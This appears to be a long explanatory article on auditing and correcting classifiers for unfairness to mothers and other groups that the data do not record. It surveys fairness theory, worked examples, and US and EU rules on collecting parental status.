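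The disparate learning process changed 43 admissions to rejections among the applicants kept for testing. Five of those 43 were women whose other features resembled those of men. Many of the applicants who gained a place were men whose other features resembled those of women. The correction raised women's predicted admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, the highest ratio the method could reach.

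The alternative was to use gender openly and set a separate admission threshold for each group. This brought the ratio of the groups' admission rates to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. On four of five public datasets, separate thresholds produced nearly equal rates, while the disparate learning process produced ratios between 69% and 102% at the same accuracy. On the fifth, which concerned income, the ratio was 53% with separate thresholds and 29% with the disparate learning process.

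These comparisons involve only one disparate learning process, and a better one might do better. But Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to all such processes. If a university will admit 30 women and 30 men, the most accurate choice is to admit the 30 of each who are most likely to be qualified. Any other choice with the same numbers replaces a stronger candidate with a weaker one of the same gender. A classifier that can't use gender may have to make such replacements, so it is never more accurate than the best classifier that can use gender and admits the same share of each group.

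The proof assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities. With limited data, using the attribute carelessly can increase errors. In preliminary tests, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, 2018) found that training a separate classifier for each group increased errors for both groups, because each classifier had fewer records to learn from.

Leaving out the attribute has no drawback if the other features reveal it completely. If gender can be computed from the other features, x, a sufficiently flexible classifier that receives only x can make the same decisions as any classifier that also receives gender. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a classifier should be no less legally suspect than one that uses gender directly.

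They also say that if the features reveal nothing about the group, the only way to equalize outcomes is to accept everybody or nobody. That is too strong for a classifier's own decisions, which would automatically have equal rates in both groups. It is true of the advertisements, because a competitor that can identify mothers creates the gap after the classifier has made its choice. (There, accepting everybody doesn't work either.)

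### Why a blind repair disturbs the ranking

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that the harm to people such as the short-haired women is not limited to one method. Their result covers predictors, for example of a candidate's salary, that don't use the protected attribute but must give both groups the same distribution of predictions. If the most accurate predictions from the recorded features don't already meet this requirement, and no combination of features reveals anyone's group for certain, the predictions must be corrected. The corrected predictor must sometimes reverse the original ranking of two members of the same group or give them the same prediction. A predictor that uses the attribute can give both groups the same distribution and preserve the ranking within each group.

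For two groups, Divol and Gaucher also work out what the most accurate blind predictor uses. Under mild conditions, it needs only two numbers about each person. The first is the best prediction from the recorded features. The second is proportional to

Δ(x) = Pr[group 1 | x] / p₁ − Pr[group 2 | x] / p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. If mothers are group 1 in the career-break example, Δ is about 1.1 for a woman with a career break and −0.9 for a woman without one. A positive value means that her features are more common among mothers. The best blind predictor therefore depends on an estimate of the very attribute that its developer has withheld.

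Generali Lince and colleagues extend this to predictors that only have to reduce the difference between groups. They show that the developer's measure of the remaining difference determines whose predictions change. One measure leads to small adjustments for the whole population, while another equalizes predictions for some people and leaves the rest unchanged.

Their theory covers predictors with and without the attribute. If a developer adds the attribute to the features, the estimated probability of belonging to a group becomes 0 or 1, and the formulas for a predictor with the attribute follow as a special case. A predictor that uses a rough substitute for the attribute falls between these two cases. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) derives the same relationship for yes-or-no classifiers. In both theories, the results depend on how much the inputs reveal about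 a person's group.

### Predicted probabilities

A similar limit applies to systems that predict probabilities. Suppose the employer wants to predict whether a bid for a woman will win the slot. Let y be 1 if it wins and 0 if not, let S be 1 for mothers and 0 for other women, and let X be the recorded features. The most accurate predictor that uses only X predicts for each woman the average outcome among women with the same features, p(X) = E[y | X].

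To find its error on mothers, multiply the error y − p(X) by S, so that only mothers count, and take the average. Among women with the same features, p(X) is constant, so this average is

E[S × y | X] − E[S | X] × E[y | X],

which is the definition of the covariance of S and y given X. Averaging over all women gives

E[S × (y − p(X))] = E[Cov(S, y | X)].

The left side is the total error on mothers divided by the number of women. Dividing it by the share of women who are mothers gives the average error per mother.

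Suppose 40% of the women are mothers, a bid wins 50% of the time for mothers and 90% for other women, and the recorded features are the same for all the women. The best prediction for each woman is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The covariance between being a mother and winning the bid is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.74 = −0.096. Dividing by the share of mothers, 0.4, gives −0.24, so the employer overestimates its chance of reaching a mother by 24 percentage points.

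An audit based on the recorded features would not reveal this error. Of the women with a prediction of 74%, exactly 74% see the advertisement, so the predictor is calibrated on every group that those features can define. The employer also cannot correct the error by changing the prediction. Predicting 50% for everyone, for example, would be right for mothers but 40 points too low for other women.

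More informative features reduce the error. The employer might also record career breaks, distributed as before. If breaks predict the outcome only because they indicate who is a mother, the best predictions are about 63% for women with a break and 83% for women without one, and the average overestimate for mothers falls from 24 points to 18. The overestimate would be 0 if the features identified every mother, if they determined the outcome, or if parental status made no difference to the outcome among women with the same features. It can also be 0 if errors in opposite directions happen to cancel out.

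In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) use the size of this total error to define multiaccuracy, which requires predictions to be right on average in every group and is weaker than multicalibration. They state that without the true group labels, no method can guarantee that a predictor meets either requirement. This is because the covariance depends on E[S × y | X], and calculating that term requires knowing S and y for the same people.

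The same covariance explains a common mistake in audits. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) analyzes a method that weights each person by the probability of belonging to a group. An auditor using this method on the two campaigns would count each woman as 0.4 of a mother and conclude that 50% of mothers saw the advertisement in each campaign. In the first campaign, the covariance is 0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2. Dividing by 0.4 gives −0.5, so the true rate is 50 percentage points below the estimate. In the second campaign, the covariance is 0 and the estimate is correct.

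The method can also mislead a loan auditor who estimates race from applicants' addresses. If white applicants are more likely to get a loan than their black neighbors, an estimate based on neighborhoods will understate the disparity.

Recording the attribute may not be enough. With parental status, the employer could predict 50% for mothers and 90% for other women, and both predictions would be right on average. But if it had to give a yes or no answer for each woman, it would be wrong for half of the mothers and a tenth of the other women. Chen and colleagues use "noise" to mean the error that remains even with the best possible predictor. They prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can equalize the groups' expected errors without additional information or worse predictions. To avoid making predictions worse, the employer would need to record whatever distinguishes the mothers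 it can reach from those it can't.

### When the attribute is required

In general, the auditor needs the attribute because people with the same recorded features may differ both in their group and in how the system treats them. In the two-campaign argument, however, the auditor has only records. An auditor who could inspect the platform's software might confirm that it tosses a coin with the same odds for everyone before looking at any bids. This check would rule out unfairness from competition without revealing who is a mother.

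A classifier can be fair without using the attribute if someone can remove the cause of the unfairness or if the recorded features predict group membership well enough. But it may then be less accurate, or treat people according to how closely they resemble a typical member of the group. An employer can therefore sometimes keep parental status out of its classifier. Even so, someone usually has to record the attribute for at least a sample of the people the system judges, unless the auditor can establish fairness from how the system works.

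## Whether employers, lenders and platforms may record parental status

Dwork and Ilvento write that attributes such as parental status are "unlikely to appear (or are illegal to collect)" in employment data. A law can forbid an organisation to ask who has children, or let it ask but forbid it to act on the answer. A law can also allow the question but treat asking it as evidence of bias, so cautious employers don't ask and the attribute is missing even though collecting it is legal. In the United States, federal law does not outright forbid employers to ask job applicants whether they have children, but hiring data is still unlikely to include parental status.

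### Questions to job applicants

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It doesn't cover parental status as such, and it doesn't outright ban asking about children, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it, warns employers against asking.

According to the EEOC's *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Marital Status or Number of Children*, employers have often used questions about marital status and children to discriminate against women. Asking only women, or only men, is clearly discriminatory, and asking everyone may still be evidence of intent to discriminate. Using the answers to deny someone a job may violate Title VII. The EEOC's *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Gender* describes questions about children and child care as "generally viewed as not job-related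 and problematic" unless a defense or exception applies.

State law can be stricter. New York State, for example, protects familial status in employment and forbids application questions that express a limitation based on it.

Under the federal advice, once an applicant has accepted an offer, the employer may ask about children if it needs the information for insurance or another legitimate business purpose. Many employers therefore know which of their employees have children, and could check whether mothers get fewer promotions. They can't use the same records to audit hiring, because the records don't cover rejected applicants. For example, an employer that finds five mothers among 50 newly hired women doesn't know whether five mothers applied or 40.

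### Sex plus

In 1966 the manufacturer Martin Marietta told Ida Phillips that it was not accepting applications from women with preschool-age children, although it employed men with children of that age. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in her case, which FindLaw reproduces, women made up 70–75% of the applicants for the job she wanted and 75–80% of the people hired. Those ranges imply that the company hired women at between 1 and 1.7 times the rate for men, so an audit by gender alone would not have detected the discrimination against mothers.

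The lower courts ruled for Martin Marietta. LDF Recollection's *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corporation Brief Amicus Curiae* quotes the appeals court's reasoning that Phillips lost the job because of the "coalescence" of being a woman and having small children, not because of either one alone. The judges correctly identified the subgroup but concluded that the law didn't protect it.

In 1971 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside, holding that Title VII does not permit one hiring policy for mothers of preschool-age children and another for fathers. Lawyers call this kind of claim "sex plus" because the employer discriminates by sex plus a second characteristic, which need not be a protected one. A court should compare people who share the second characteristic, so in this case it compares mothers with fathers.

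The Court said Martin Marietta might be able to justify the rule if it could prove that family obligations affected women's work more than men's. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that an employer can't rely on stereotypes about mothers, though it can require all parents to arrange child care.

Phillips did not need a dataset, because the company had told her its rule. In Dwork and Ilvento's advertising example, nobody has such a rule. After the job advertiser's correction, its advertisement reaches 20 of the 40 new fathers and none of the 40 new mothers, the disparity that a sex-plus comparison is meant to detect. This happens even though the advertiser bids on new mothers more often than on new fathers, because it loses the mothers to a competitor. In the variant where the competitor takes all new parents, the advertisement reaches neither group, so comparing mothers with fathers shows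 no difference.

### Disparate impact since 2025

Unintended exclusion fits better under disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group and the employer can't justify it. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it. Executive Order 14281 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Seyfarth Shaw, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). On September 15, 2025, the EEOC told its field offices to close all disparate-impact investigations by the end of the month. According to Seyfarth Shaw, the agency gave people whose charges rested only on this theory a letter allowing them to sue on their own. One of them, a former Amazon delivery driver, then sued the EEOC for closing her case.

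Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims, so private plaintiffs can bring them. But they now have to find the evidence without the EEOC's investigators, and there may soon be less of it. The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in place since 1978. That would also remove the provisions requiring employers to keep enough records to assess the impact of their selection procedures, according to ASE's *What's New at the EEOC*. Another proposal would end mandatory demographic reporting, according to Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*. Auditors who now lack data only on parental status could in future lack data on race and sex as well.

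### Lenders and housing

Lenders face almost the opposite restriction from employers. They may ask about children, but for many loans they may not ask about sex. These limits are in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of Regulation B, with which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender may ask how many dependents an applicant has, how old they are and what they cost, provided it asks without regard to sex, marital status or any other prohibited basis. The lender may not ask about birth control, the ability to have children or plans to have them.

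Regulation B, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), also bars lenders from evaluating creditworthiness using assumptions or aggregate statistics about how likely any category of people is to bear or rear children. A lender could record that a 30-year-old applicant has two dependents, but could not rate a childless applicant lower because women her age often have children.

The general ban on asking about sex has exceptions. For most mortgages, lenders have to request applicants' race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor them. For other loans, a lender may ask in order to test its own compliance. Whether an auditor can compare mothers with fathers therefore depends on the kind of decision:

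| People in the records | Is sex on record? | Are children on record? |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | Often, for monitoring | Rarely |
| Employees | Usually | Often, if the employer needs the information for benefits |
| Mortgage applicants | Usually, because lenders have to request it | Yes, if the lender asks about dependents |
| Applicants for most other personal loans | Only under an exception, such as a self-test | Yes, if the lender asks about dependents |

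Dependents only approximate parental status, since they can include an elderly parent. But a mortgage lender can often run the audit that Dwork and Ilvento thought impossible for an employer.

A lender's obligations after such a result are in dispute. Regulation B recognised disparate impact for decades under the name "effects test". The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, as now in force, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Under this rule, a lender that gives worse terms to everyone with dependents does not violate the Act merely because the policy affects women more than men.

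The amendment took effect on July 21, 2026. Fair-lending groups and two analytics firms had already sued to overturn it, but Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The two sides will still be filing arguments in January 2027.

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination based on familial status, which mainly means having children under 18 in the household but also covers pregnancy. The ban extends to home loans, according to the CFPB's *I want to apply for a mortgage or home equity loan*. A mother refused a mortgage because of her children can therefore complain of discrimination against parents without showing that the lender treated a father better. Disparate-impact liability remained in force under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws when the CFPB issued its Regulation B rule in April 2026, according to Mondaq's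 *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.

### Pregnancy and parenthood in the European Union

EU data protection law gives extra protection to special categories of personal data. The list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces, covers health, genetic data, sex life, sexual orientation, race, ethnicity, union membership, political, religious or philosophical views, and biometric data used for identification. It doesn't include parental status or gender. An employer that records who has children still needs a lawful reason and may keep no more data than its purpose requires, but it doesn't need the special justification required for recording ethnicity. Recording a pregnancy does require that justification, because pregnancy is also health information.

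Discrimination law also treats pregnancy differently from parenthood. In Dekker (1990), a Dutch youth training centre had refused to hire its preferred candidate, Elisabeth Dekker, because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. All the candidates were women, so there was no man to compare her with. The European Court of Justice still held that the refusal was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant.

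Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that using a criterion "inseparably linked" to a protected ground can amount to direct discrimination, which an employer can hardly ever justify. Parenthood is not inseparably linked to sex, since men have children too. It is also not among the protected grounds they list for employment: sex or gender, age, disability, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, and religion or belief. A separate EU directive protects workers who apply for or take parental leave.

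A mother disadvantaged by a neutral rule can still claim indirect sex discrimination. In the leading case, the German company Bilka excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme. Because far more women than men worked part-time, the exclusion could be discriminatory unless the company had an objective justification. A mother might bring the same claim against a hiring program that marks down career breaks. But a claimant who relies on statistics must show that women as a group do worse, and in the advertising example the employer's correction has removed the gap between women and men.

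The EU Court has been reluctant to combine grounds of discrimination. Weerts and colleagues report that in Parris the court found there could be no combined discrimination by age and sexual orientation if neither kind could be proved separately. An American court ruled similarly against the black women who sued General Motors.

Platforms and consumer advertisers have more freedom than employers. The EU's ban on sex discrimination in goods and services exempts advertising, so a home-goods company may target its advertisements at mothers. The Digital Services Act bars platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people on special categories of data, which do not include parental status. In both the EU and the United States, a company that outbids an employer to advertise to mothers may therefore know which people are mothers, while the employer has good legal reasons not to collect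 that information.

### The AI Act's exception for bias detection

The EU's AI Act allows organisations to process special categories of data when they need it to find and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for companies that develop high-risk systems, which include programs for screening applicants and targeting job advertisements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the developers and users of other AI systems. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

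The permission comes with six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies current security methods, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
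- Its records explain why it had to process the data.

Parental status is not a special category of data, so an employer doesn't need Article 4a to record it. The article matters when an auditor wants to examine parental status in combination with a special category, as with Muslim mothers or mothers with a disability. Either way, the ordinary data protection rules would still govern the record of who has children.

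Article 4a is mainly a permission, and for organisations outside the original provision it expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Omnibus postponed the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A second Digital Omnibus, which would amend the data protection law itself, was still in the legislative process on July 1, 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

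### What mandatory audits measure

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The law specifies which groups the audit must cover.

The auditor computes an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The city requires ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of the two, or 23 in all. Testing the combinations helps prevent fairness gerrymandering. For example, if a tool accepted only black men and white women, the audit would show a ratio of 0 for black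 women.

Parents are not among the 23 groups. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, but none of the 40 women in that group who have children. If the pattern is the same in every racial group, all 23 ratios are 1, and the employer can publish a perfect result without testing for any effect on mothers. Yet the city's human rights law has protected caregivers, including parents of young children, against job discrimination since 2016.

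The audit has other gaps. An auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and must report how many of the people assessed have an unknown category. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and still comply. The law also covers only people who have applied, so a mother who never saw the job advertisement does not appear in the data.

Newer laws add duties but don't close this gap. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against groups protected by its employment law, which since 2025 have included people with family responsibilities. This gives Illinois parents a claim that Title VII does not, but employers don't have to test for such effects in advance. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, including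 non-discrimination, and to pay for an independent audit every year. It doesn't specify which groups the platform should compare, so an audit doesn't have to include parents.

### The dispute over collecting the data

The argument for recording parental status is that an auditor generally can't detect unfairness to parents without it. EU legislators accept this reasoning for other attributes. In the preamble to the Omnibus, they describe bias detection as a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination.

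The first argument against recording parental status is the EEOC's reason for discouraging the question. A hiring manager who learns that an applicant has three small children can't forget it, and may misuse it even if the stated purpose was monitoring. Even honest employers have reason to hesitate, because the answers could later serve as evidence against them. The data can also leak or be reused for other purposes. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities reviewed the Omnibus proposal in January 2026 and recommended that organisations process special categories of data for bias detection only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards.

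Applicants may also refuse to answer, or lie. Suppose 40 mothers and 60 other women apply for a job, and the employer interviews 10 of the mothers (25%) and 30 of the others (50%). If 20 mothers decline to answer, the interview rate among the remaining 20 could be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on who declined. In the worst case, the employer rejected all 20 who declined, and the records show no gap between mothers and other women.

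False answers also distort the result. If a random half of the mothers say they have no children, the recorded interview rate is 25% for mothers and about 44% for everyone else, so the gap appears to be 19 percentage points instead of 25. The people with the most to fear from an employer have the strongest reason to hide that they have children, so the data may be least accurate where discrimination is worst.

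Neither argument settles the matter for every use. An advertiser deciding whom to bid on has little need to know who has children unless it is trying to correct a known problem. A one-off study of a few hundred volunteers carries less risk than a permanent column in a hiring database, and may be enough to reveal a large disparity. It also avoids storing information that goes out of date, since applicants without children may have them a year later.

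### Giving the attribute only to an auditor

Much of the dispute is about the employer's access to the answers, so one compromise is to let an auditor hold them and keep them from whoever makes the decisions. US credit law already has a version of this. A lender that asks about sex or race for a self-test must tell applicants that answering is optional, that the information is for monitoring its compliance, and that the law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. It must also tell them if it will record the information from appearance or surname when they don't answer. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* adds that a lender evaluating creditworthiness may not consider information it is allowed to hold only for a self-test. Federal law also keeps the results of a qualifying self-test confidential if the lender corrects the problems it finds, which reduces lenders'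 incentive to avoid testing.

An employer could use a similar arrangement to record whether applicants have children. Applicants would answer on a separate form that goes to a compliance team, which would keep the answers from the hiring managers and out of the ranking program. This relies on the employer to police itself, and applicants may not believe that their answers are kept separate. It also doesn't remove the legal risk in the United States, because the EEOC's guidance makes no explicit exception for audits of applicants.

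Handing the answers to an outside organisation should reassure applicants more. The employer would send it a list of decisions under code numbers and get back only totals, such as the interview rates of mothers and other women. To design a fix like the bids based on career breaks, the employer would also need totals such as how common career breaks are in each group, but it still wouldn't need any individual's answer.

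The fourth condition of Article 4a, which applies to special categories of data in the EU but not to parental status, bans access by other parties. Read literally, it stops an employer that relies on the article from passing ethnicity data to an outside auditor. The ban protects people against leaks, but it also favors audits by the organisation under suspicion.

Cryptography can reduce how much applicants must trust any single organisation. In secret sharing, a standard technique, each applicant's device records 1 if she has children and 0 if she has none. It then splits this answer into two numbers and sends them to separate organisations. The first number is random, and the device chooses the second so that the last three digits of their sum give the answer. A mother's device might send 637 to one organisation and 364 to the other, which add up to 1,001, so the answer is 1. Neither organisation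 can tell from its number alone whether she has children.

Suppose 100 women apply and the employer interviews 50. Each organisation adds up the numbers it holds for all the applicants, then does the same for those interviewed. If the totals for the applicants are 731 and 309, they add up to 1,040, and dropping the thousand shows that 40 of the applicants are mothers. If the totals for those interviewed are 412 and 588, they add up to 1,000, so none of the women interviewed is a mother. The auditor has found the exclusion without anyone having a list of who has children.

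The protection fails if the two organisations compare their files, or if someone requests a total for a group so small that the total reveals an individual's answer. The method also does not make applicants answer truthfully, although they may be more willing to if the employer will never see their answers.

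## Ways to protect a subgroup that the data do not record

An auditor who can't find out who has children can't measure how a system treats mothers, but can calculate the best and worst results for mothers that fit the available records, or use other features to guess who is a mother. A developer can try to treat similar people alike, or train a model to do well for whichever people it serves worst, without naming any group. The platform's coin toss between advertisers also protects unrecorded groups, but only from the effects of competition.

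### Bounds on the mothers' rate

In the earlier example of two campaigns with identical records, the advertisement reached 50 of 100 women. Of those 100 women, 40 were mothers, so the share of mothers it reached could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The range narrows if some feature picks out a set of women who are mostly mothers. Suppose 80 of 100 women with this feature are mothers, and the advertisement again reaches 50 of the 100. Only 20 of these women are not mothers, so at least 30 of the 50 it reaches are mothers, and at most all 50 are. The advertisement therefore reaches between 37.5% (30/80) and 62.5% (50/80) of the 80 mothers.

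In general, if the advertisement reaches a share r of the women with certain features, and a share s of those women are mothers, then the share who are mothers and saw the advertisement is between

max(0, r + s − 1) and min(r, s).

Dividing both limits by s gives the range for the mothers' rate. The range shrinks as s approaches 1, or as r approaches 0 or 1.

### Combining two files

An auditor can combine an employer's file of decisions with a census that records who has children. Kallus and colleagues apply the limits above to each combination of features that appears in both files, then add up the results. They prove that, without further assumptions, this gives the narrowest possible range for the difference between two groups.

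Take the earlier example in which 30 of 45 women with a career break are mothers, as are 10 of 55 women without one. The table shows two ways in which an advertisement could reach 50 of these 100 women:

| Reached with a career break | Reached without one | Possible rate for mothers | Possible rate for other women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 of 45 | 27 of 55 | 20% to 83% | 28% to 70% |
| 5 of 45 | 45 of 55 | 0% to 38% | 58% to 83% |

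In the first row, the auditor can't tell which group did better. In the second, mothers did worse by at least 21 percentage points, and the auditor can prove it without knowing whether any particular woman has children.

The proof requires the share of mothers among women with a career break to be the same in the census as in the employer's file, although the proportion of women with a break may differ. If only 15 of the 45 women with a break in the employer's file were mothers, because many mothers with a break are not looking for work, the possible rates in the second row would be 0% to 60% for mothers and 47% to 67% for other women. The auditor's conclusion would then no longer follow.

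Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county, income or both to link the files. The applicants had reported their race, so the researchers could check the results. Each range contained the true difference in approval rates between one racial group and the rest, but the ranges were wide and all included zero.

The method worked better on data about 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. Genes that affect the right dose also vary with ancestry, so they strongly predict both a patient's race and the dose an algorithm will recommend. Using these genes to link race and recommended dose, the researchers found that the algorithm was less likely to identify a need for a high dose in Asian patients than in others. They could not tell whether it identified this need more often in white or in black patients.

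The tests in *Beyond Internal Data* also produced wide ranges. In 25,000 simulated audits, the range always contained the true difference between two groups' rates, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average. The average of all the possible values is not a safe substitute for the range, because it was typically off by about 15 points in individual audits, even though its errors nearly cancelled out across all of them.

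A wide range can still be useful. For one classifier trained on the Adult income data, every possible ratio of women's to men's rates of favorable predictions was below the 80% rule's threshold of 0.8. An employer with such a result would know it had a problem, but not how large the problem was. The simulations and this test used only three yes-or-no variables, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

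An auditor can get a single figure by assuming how the two files are related. Under two such assumptions, the estimated ratio between groups was within about 0.001 of the truth on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, but was off by 0.05 and 0.16 on Adult. Without the true figures, an auditor could not tell whether a dataset was more like COMPAS or Adult. A companion paper, also called *Beyond Internal Data*, uses such assumptions to generate complete records for artificial people. Fairness measures computed on these records closely matched the real ones, but the researchers had simulated the separate files, so the test did not involve the mismatches between a real census and a real employer's file.

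### Guessing the group from other features

Many auditors use a proxy instead. In US lending and health care, the usual proxy for race is a probability computed from a person's surname and address. According to Kallus and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this proxy in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

Developers can also use proxies to correct a classifier. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, tested this on a system that recommends local businesses. They wanted it to recommend small, medium and large businesses as often as each deserved, but they treated the sizes as unknown and grouped businesses by the number of photos users had submitted. Correcting the system for the photo groups reduced the average error across the true size groups from 9.3 to 6.6 percentage points, while correcting it for the true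 sizes reduced the error to 0.3.

Even a proxy that seems unrelated to the group can help. On the Adult data, correcting predictions by race cut the corresponding error for gender from 2.8 to 1.5 points. But Gupta and colleagues also show that a poor proxy can make a classifier less accurate and less fair to the group it stands in for.

Other researchers treat the proxy as a noisy version of the true attribute. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) uses robust optimization, which looks for a solution that works even in the worst case within a specified range of errors. Such methods require some knowledge of how often and in what way the recorded groups are wrong.

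Bharti and colleagues need only the proxy's overall error rate. Their result covers both multiaccuracy and multicalibration. Let f be a person's predicted probability and y the outcome, and let g be 1 for members of the true group and 0 for others. The violation of multiaccuracy is

V(g) = | E[g × (f − y)] |,

which is the group's average error multiplied by its share of the population. If ĝ is the proxy group, e the share of people whom the proxy puts on the wrong side, and m the mean squared error of the predictions, then

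V(g) ≤ V(ĝ) + min(e, √(m × e)).

The true group and the proxy group differ only in the people the proxy misclassifies. A prediction can't be off by more than 1, so these people can change the total by at most e. If the predictions are accurate, so that m is small, √(m × e) is the tighter limit. The same inequality holds for multicalibration, with a calibration error in place of V.

The employer that predicts whether its bids will win can use career breaks as a proxy for motherhood. This misclassifies 25 of 100 women, the ten mothers without a break and the 15 other women with one, so e is 0.25. The predictions are right on average for women with a break, so V(ĝ) is 0, and their mean squared error m is about 0.18. The limit is therefore √(0.18 × 0.25), or 0.21, and dividing it by the mothers' share of 0.4 gives a maximum average error of 53 percentage points for mothers. Their true average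 error was 18 points, so the guarantee is correct but too loose to be very useful. If the proxy misclassified only 2% of women, and the predictions were again right on average for the proxy group, the maximum average error for mothers would be 5 points.

Bharti and colleagues tested the method by hiding race, sex or both from three models, then correcting each model until it was nearly multicalibrated for the proxy groups. The correction repeatedly finds a proxy group and a predicted value that don't match the actual outcomes, and changes the prediction to the observed rate. The last two columns show the largest possible violation for any of the true groups:

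| People in the data | Prediction | Hidden attributes | Examples of proxy error | Limit before | Limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working adults in California | Income above $50,000 | Race | Black women 2.7%, white women 12.2% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Californians with low incomes | Public health insurance | Sex | Black women 0.5%, all women 7.9% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Patients with chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | Black women 2.0%, all women 2.7% | 0.42 | 0.13 |

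All three models were decision trees. Two other models for the X-rays started with limits of 0.11 and 0.12, and correcting them made little difference.

As with subgroup fairness, weighting by size weakens the protection of small groups. V cannot exceed the group's share of the population, so a limit of 0.13 guarantees nothing to a group that makes up less than 13%. A proxy's low error rate can also mislead when the group is small. If a group makes up 3% of the population, a proxy that never identifies anyone as a member is wrong only 3% of the time.

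Someone also has to measure e, which requires a file that contains both the features and the true attribute. Bharti and colleagues assume that whoever develops the proxy has such a file. The employer can therefore use a proxy in place of the attribute only if another organization has recorded the attribute for similar people.

### Proxies for parenthood

Bharti and colleagues tested proxies for race and sex, not parenthood. But their health insurance data include whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months, which helped the proxies identify women. This feature would indicate new motherhood even more directly, but it would miss adoptive mothers, mothers of older children and all fathers, and an employer is unlikely to have it.

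Employers are more likely to know about career breaks, which people also take to study, recover from illness or care for a parent. Lenders may know how many dependents an applicant has. Retailers and advertisers can see who buys baby clothes, although some buyers are grandparents and friends. The companies with the best proxies for motherhood are therefore probably the ones outbidding the employer.

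Guessing who is a mother can itself be an intrusion. An applicant can decline to answer a question, but she can't refuse or correct a guess she doesn't know about. A manager could misuse a note that she "probably has young children" as easily as her own answer. The EU's rules on health data and the US ban on lenders' assumptions about childbearing may also restrict such guesses.

Bharti and colleagues defend proxies by pointing out that predictive models often learn sensitive attributes indirectly anyway. That is a good reason to test the models, but a weaker one for storing a guess about every applicant in a database where people can look it up. Combining two files avoids storing such guesses, since the auditor needs only totals, such as the share of mothers among women with career breaks.

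Asking people about an attribute may also be more respectful than guessing it. Weber, Botros and colleagues (2020), in *Black Loans Matter*, call it "a strange policy framework" to keep race from US lenders and then have them reconstruct it from names and addresses. They suggest considering a voluntary question instead. The same reasoning applies to parenthood, at least when applicants can trust whoever holds the answers.

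### Treating similar people alike

Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions, without defining any groups. Weber and colleagues argue that this is more practical than listing subgroups when there are many of them or nobody knows which ones matter. Their main evidence is an experiment by Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*.

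The experiment used about 45,000 records from the Adult income data. The researchers did not treat the "relationship" feature as protected, although its values, such as husband, wife and unmarried, are closely related to gender. To test whether a classifier relied on this feature, they made two copies of each record that differed only in having "husband" or "wife" as its value, and counted how often both copies got the same prediction.

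| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Gender gap | Same prediction for "husband" and "wife" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 17.9 points | 84.8% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 8.2 points | 80.7% |
| Individually fair training | 78.9% | 6.8 points | 93.4% |

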